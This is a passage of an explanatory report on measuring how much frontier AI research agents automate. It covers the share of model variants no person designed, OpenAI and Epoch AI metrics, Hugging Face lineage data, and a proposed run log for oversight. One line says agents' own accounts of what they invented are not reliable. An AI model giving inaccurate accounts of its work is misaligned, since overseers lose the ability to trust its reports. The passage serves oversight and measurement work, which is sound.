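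The proposal also includes mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports these ideas but warns that a company acting in bad faith could easily game a risk report, and that tests achieve little if nothing happens when a model fails.

Several bills in Congress would let the government make some of these decisions. The Frontier Act would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut their systems down.

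Without such laws, a company that waits risks falling behind rivals that don't. It may also have paid already for computing power that it would leave unused. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that these commitments give the company a strong incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend it.

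## Measuring the share of variants no person designed

As of early December 2026, no major AI developer appears to publish the share of its training runs that agents propose or launch. The closest company figures measure other things. Anthropic's 26% is a share of research and development work, MiniMax's 30% to 50% is a share of one team's workflow, and Google's 75% is a share of new code. OpenAI's 35% for launching training runs is a success rate on tasks that researchers gave to agents.

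The share is easier to find for single projects. In Anthropic's April study of weak-to-strong training, agents designed every experiment, so the share was 100%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, four of the first 77 records, or about 5%, credit an AI agent. But the records include only successful attempts. Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of that contest in two weeks, so agents' share of all attempts could be much larger.

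Neither project is typical of a whole company. An Anthropic employee quoted in June 2026 said that people usually come up with the ideas, and models implement and test them much faster than before.

The quantity itself is simple to define:

share = machine-originated variants / all variants

A variant is machine-originated if a machine proposed the change that distinguishes it and no person specified that change. By this definition, a random configuration in a sweep is machine-originated even though a person set the ranges.

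### How the unit changes the answer

Counting variants gives a five-minute test the same weight as a frontier model. A more general formula lets each variant have its own weight:

share = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i

Here m_i is 1 if variant i is machine-originated and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the variant's weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives the share by count. Setting each weight to the run's GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors times the hours they ran) gives the share by compute. Setting the weight to 1 for released models and 0 for all other variants gives the share among released models.

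The choice makes a large difference. In this invented example, a company trains these models in one month, and each run produces a different variant.

| Kind of run | Runs | GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep runs | 7,000 | 10 | 70,000 |
| Small runs proposed by agents | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Small runs designed by people | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Larger runs designed by people | 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
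| Final run designed by people | 1 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Total | 10,041 | | 5,500,000 |

The company releases only the model from the final run. Its machine-originated share could then be any of the following.

| What counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps and agent proposals, by number of runs | 9,000 / 10,041 | 90% |
| Agent proposals only, by number of runs | 2,000 / 10,041 | 20% |
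| Sweeps and agent proposals, by compute | 90,000 / 5,500,000 | 1.6% |
| Agent proposals only, by compute | 20,000 / 5,500,000 | 0.4% |
| Released models | 0 / 1 | 0% |

A company could truthfully announce that machines originate 90% of its new models, or that people design every model it releases.

The share by count is useful for estimating how much work reviewing everything would take. At five minutes each, checking the 9,000 machine-originated variants would take 750 hours a month. But the most important possible change would be for agents to begin designing the 40 larger runs and the final one as well. That would raise the share by count only from 89.6% to 90.0%, but the share by compute from 1.6% to 99.8%.

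Even the share by count depends on what the company treats as one variant. Suppose the 7,000 sweep runs came from 70 sweeps of 100 runs each. If the company counts each sweep as one experiment that a person designed, agents proposed 2,000 of 3,111 experiments, or 64%. Now suppose the company counts every sweep run separately, but the agents tested only 250 recipes, running each eight times to average out chance. Repeat runs don't create new variants, so the agents' share falls from 20% to 3%.

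The share by compute depends just as much on the size of the small runs. If each small run took 1,000 GPU-hours instead of 10, agent proposals would account for 13% of the compute instead of 0.4%.

The zero for released models can also mislead, because people may build a released model's recipe partly from changes that agents found. If the final recipe differs from the previous model's in 20 ways and agents discovered six of them in small runs, agents originated 30% of the changes. The share of released models is still zero, because a person put the recipe together. For Karpathy's nanochat, one agent found all of the roughly 20 changes in the first round.

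The share of accepted changes that came from agents is probably the best single measure of how much automation shapes a frontier model, because it leaves out the thousands of discarded variants but still includes agents' successful ideas. However, it counts all changes equally, and one of the 20 may matter more than all the others together. Removing the changes one at a time and retraining would show their relative importance, but only on models small enough to train repeatedly.

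### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's September 2026 report has some of the most detailed public data on how much work agents do inside a frontier company. In mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so agents accounted for about 76% of the combined hours (3.1 out of 4.1). The ratio counts the hours of parallel agents separately, so a researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each reaches it in one day.

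Hours are a poor measure of the number of variants. An agent might spend ten hours watching one run that a person designed, or ten minutes writing a configuration file that starts 100 runs. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, as anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, some of whom may rarely train a model.

In mid-August, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, that figure had risen to $2,400, according to OpenAI's November update. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, the daily figure rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000.

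Between September and October, median usage rose by 62% and the 90th percentile by 105%, so the gap between the heaviest users and typical users widened. If the heaviest users also let agents propose the most experiments, a small group could account for most of the company's variants that no person designed. A survey of typical researchers would then underestimate the share of such variants.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Researchers clearly find agents valuable, but they might value an agent that only fixes bugs as highly as one that designs experiments.

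The closest OpenAI comes to counting variants is its record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026. The difficulty in interpreting this record is that

experiments per person = compute per person / compute per experiment

If each person has 1,000 GPU-hours a week and an experiment takes 100, each person can run 10 experiments a week. Doubling the compute allows 20, even if agents contribute nothing. OpenAI notes that its compute has grown significantly since 2025, but the September report says only that the number of experiments rose along with the use of Codex, and doesn't estimate how much of the increase came from the added compute. Even if Codex caused the entire increase, that wouldn't show that agents proposed more of the experiments, because people can test more of their own ideas when an agent writes the code.

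METR examined a similar question at Anthropic and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason the company's models were improving faster, according to The Indian Express. That result is about the pace of improvement at a different company, so it can't explain OpenAI's experiment counts.

OpenAI's data on planning are more direct evidence of who comes up with the ideas. The company sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of work. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

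This suggests that agents were not setting OpenAI's research agenda. It is weaker evidence about individual variants, because Epoch AI classes choosing what to work on as "decide" but coming up with research ideas as "design". An agent that suggests a new learning-rate schedule is doing design work, so its suggestion might not appear under planning. Measuring output in tokens also makes decisions look small. Lowering a learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0002 takes a few tokens, while the code for the run may take thousands.

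Human intervention is also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but its figure counts an intervention whether the person corrected a file name or replaced the agent's idea with a better one. In the first case, the agent could still have designed the variant.

The November update reports that agents completed 35% of such tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March. This is compatible with frequent intervention because the 35% is a share of all tasks, while the intervention rate is a share of successes. For example, if agents succeeded at 75 of 100 tasks, 40 with help and 35 without, 53% of the successes would have involved help.

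### Rating tasks instead of counting variants

Epoch AI proposes tracking automation with a detailed list of the tasks AI researchers do. Economists already use O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 jobs, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists is analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

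Epoch AI lists more than 60 tasks in six categories. The "run" category, for example, consists of monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large groups of processors working, and keeping deployed models available. Epoch AI's researchers split a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. They took particular care with tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe. They then rated how far current AI automates each task.

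| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
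| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" closely matches a rating of 4. At that level, a person may have requested and approved a new variant without choosing any of the details that make it different, whereas at level 3 a person still makes the decisions. A company could therefore use the boundary between levels 3 and 4 as a rough test of whether a variant is machine-originated.

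An average of the ratings would be much less useful because it could suggest a high level of automation even when people still design every variant. If 50 tasks were rated 4 and 10 were rated 1, the average would be 3.5, even if those 10 included every task in which someone chooses what to train.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective and calls the list a first attempt. The list could become outdated if AI systems start doing research in ways that don't resemble human work. For instance, they may not need to write memos summarizing their results if they can share information in other ways.

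Epoch AI suggests that companies could classify their records of agent use into activities such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". This would come closer to measuring the share of variants no person designed, because most agent-proposed variants would begin with the second activity. If companies also linked those records to the training runs that followed, they could count the variants directly.

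### Metrics that companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of automation in AI research, from benchmark scores to the number of researchers a company employs. None counts variants by who proposed the change, but three would provide useful evidence.

One proposed survey would ask staff about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or dividing compute among teams. For each decision, staff would report whether AI had suggested the options, analyzed the data, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial AI's involvement was and describe how people oversaw it.

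The survey could be part of the approval process that companies already use for large runs. In the invented month, 41 questionnaires would cover 98% of the compute. But the answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to consider the results highly sensitive, because the results would reveal how the companies make decisions.

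Another metric is how a company divides its compute among pretraining, post-training, experiments, evaluation, the agents its staff use, and the models it runs for customers. If the staff's agents use a growing amount of compute relative to customers, research is probably becoming more automated. For example, if the agents' use rises from 10 to 30 units while customer use rises from 100 to 120, the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.25. This ratio helps separate automation from general growth, although a drop in customer demand would also raise it.

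Companies already track their compute closely, and software could label each job by type. But a label such as "experiment" doesn't show who designed the experiment. The invented company would report 500,000 GPU-hours of experiments whether agents had proposed 2,000 of the experiments or none.

The third is a list of what agents may do with different levels of human approval, including launching training runs and deploying models. For example, a rule might let agents start any run of up to 100 GPU-hours without approval. Such a list is fairly easy to compile because companies have to set these permissions anyway. It shows what agents are allowed to do rather than how often they do it, and practice may differ from the rules if staff routinely grant exceptions.

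The metrics are more informative together. If a company let agents launch small runs and found from its records that most of its experiments were small runs, it would have good reason to investigate who was proposing them.

Outsiders would find most of these numbers hard to check, because the companies would collect them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest that independent organizations help gather the data and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. They also point out that many of the metrics detect automation only after it has happened.

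### What public model repositories record

Companies keep their experimental models private, but millions of other models are available on Hugging Face. Developers who upload a model can name the "parent" model they started from, so researchers can reconstruct family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) does this for 1.86 million models. In one tree, a Granite model from IBM has 146 descendants across five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantized.

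A later census, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,556,240 models as of February 3, 2026. It divides the derived models into four types. One type is the adapter, a small set of new weights that developers train and attach to an otherwise unchanged model.

| Type | Models | Share of the four types |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 | 41% |
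| Fine-tuned models | 243,502 | 37% |
| Quantized models | 124,908 | 19% |
| Merged models | 14,455 | 2% |

The census also counted 61,386 base models. Together with the four types, these add up to more than the 685,139 models in the network, so some models must appear under more than one type.

Merges make up a surprisingly small share, given how little compute they take. One likely reason is that people upload only the results they want to keep. Sakana AI's search over weights, for example, built 1,000 merged models to find one. A repository that lists only that one omits the other 999, so public records could greatly understate the machine-originated share.

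The labels are also imprecise. The network labels NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of two models, one that processes images and one that processes text. Their architectures differ, so their weights can't be averaged, and the "merge" instead joins them as components of a larger model.

Wei and colleagues found valid lineage information for only 750,495 models, 29% of the total. The rest include both original models and derived models whose developers didn't name a parent, and the records don't distinguish between them. Even well-known relationships can be missing. Laufer and colleagues note that two sizes of Qwen1.5 appear as unrelated families, and the later census has no link from Qwen2 to Qwen3.

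Descriptions of how developers made their models are even scarcer. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (2026) examines 2,942,466 models, 1,145,805 of them from 2025. A bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a product. On average, the models' description pages, called model cards, supplied only 19.5% of the documentation such a list should contain.

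About 30% of the derived models in the census by Laufer and colleagues have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". These phrases describe how the card was written, so they are not evidence that the model's development was automated. A person may still have chosen every training setting. The phrases appear for fine-tuned models and adapters but not for merged or quantized ones, which suggests that common training software writes the cards.

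Simple counts also treat a model that nobody builds on the same as one with thousands of descendants. In the 2026 census, fewer than 5% of the derived models have recorded descendants of their own. For those that do, Wei and colleagues measured whether later developers built on the new model or went back to its parent:

index = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

X is the number of later models that derive only from the new model, Z is the number that derive only from its parent, and Y is the number that derive from both. If three later models derive only from the new model, two only from its parent and one from both, the index is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. The measured average was −0.53 over the 90 days after a model's release, so developers usually kept building on the parent. Most published variants therefore have little influence on later models, whether or not a person designed them.

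Researchers can recover some missing history from the weights themselves. In 2024, its promoters presented a model called Reflection-70B as a breakthrough, until other developers compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims didn't hold up. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that compares small samples of weights, called fingerprints, to check which models are related. For a merged model, it can also estimate how much each parent contributed. With K possible parents, it looks for the coefficients that minimize

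‖f − (c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_K f_K)‖²

where f is the merged model's fingerprint and f₁ to f_K are those of the possible parents. For a plain average, the coefficients can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose two weights are 1.4 and 2.0 in one parent, 0.8 and 2.6 in the other, and 1.25 and 2.15 in the merged model. The only coefficients that fit are 75% and 25%, since 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.25 and 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 2.6 = 2.15.

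The method worked on merges with published recipes, but it can't be used to determine who chose the recipe. In one of the post-training experiments, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose a merge of 25% and 75%, and a person who picked the same proportions would have produced exactly the same weights. Knowing who chose the recipe therefore requires a record made when the variant is created.

### What a run log would need

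A developer could calculate all the shares above from a log with one entry for each training run. The software that launches the runs should write the entries, because Epoch AI's test of invention showed that agents' own accounts aren't reliable enough. OpenAI could attach this information to the ID that Control Room already gives each agent job.

The hardest part is deciding who came up with a change when a person and an agent both contributed. For example, if a researcher asks only for a learning rate that falls near the end of training, the log should list the general idea as the researcher's and the details as the agent's.

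The company can then report a range instead of forcing every variant into one category. If people had suggested the general idea for 1,500 of the 2,000 agent-proposed runs in the invented month, agents' share by count would be 5% if those 1,500 runs were left out of the agents' total and 20% if they were included.

Auditors wouldn't have to check every entry. For a random sample of n runs and a true share of p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

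1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the share were 20%, a sample of 400 small runs would estimate it to within about four percentage points. The auditors could then examine each of the 41 large runs, because those runs account for almost all the compute.

The log would need these fields:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Variant | An ID shared by all runs of the same recipe, plus each run's random seed |
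| Parents | The starting checkpoint or, for a merge, all the source models and their coefficients |
| Changes | Every difference in code, data and settings from the previous recipe |
| Origin | The person, search program or agent that chose each change, including the agent's model and scaffold version |
| Human input | The request, ranges or list of options that a person supplied |
| Search | The sweep or longer search that the run belongs to |
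| Launch | Who or what started the run, who approved it, and whether the approval covered that run or a whole budget |
| Interventions | Anything a person changed while the agent was working |
| Compute | GPU-hours for training and evaluation, and the compute the agent itself used |
| Decision | Who or what kept or discarded the variant, and the test results behind that choice |
| Later use | Any larger run or released model that adopted the change |

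The software would have to update the last field long after a run ended, because an agent might find a useful change in March that engineers add to a large run in June and release in September. Without that update, the log would show that an agent had proposed a successful experiment, but not that the change had reached the public.
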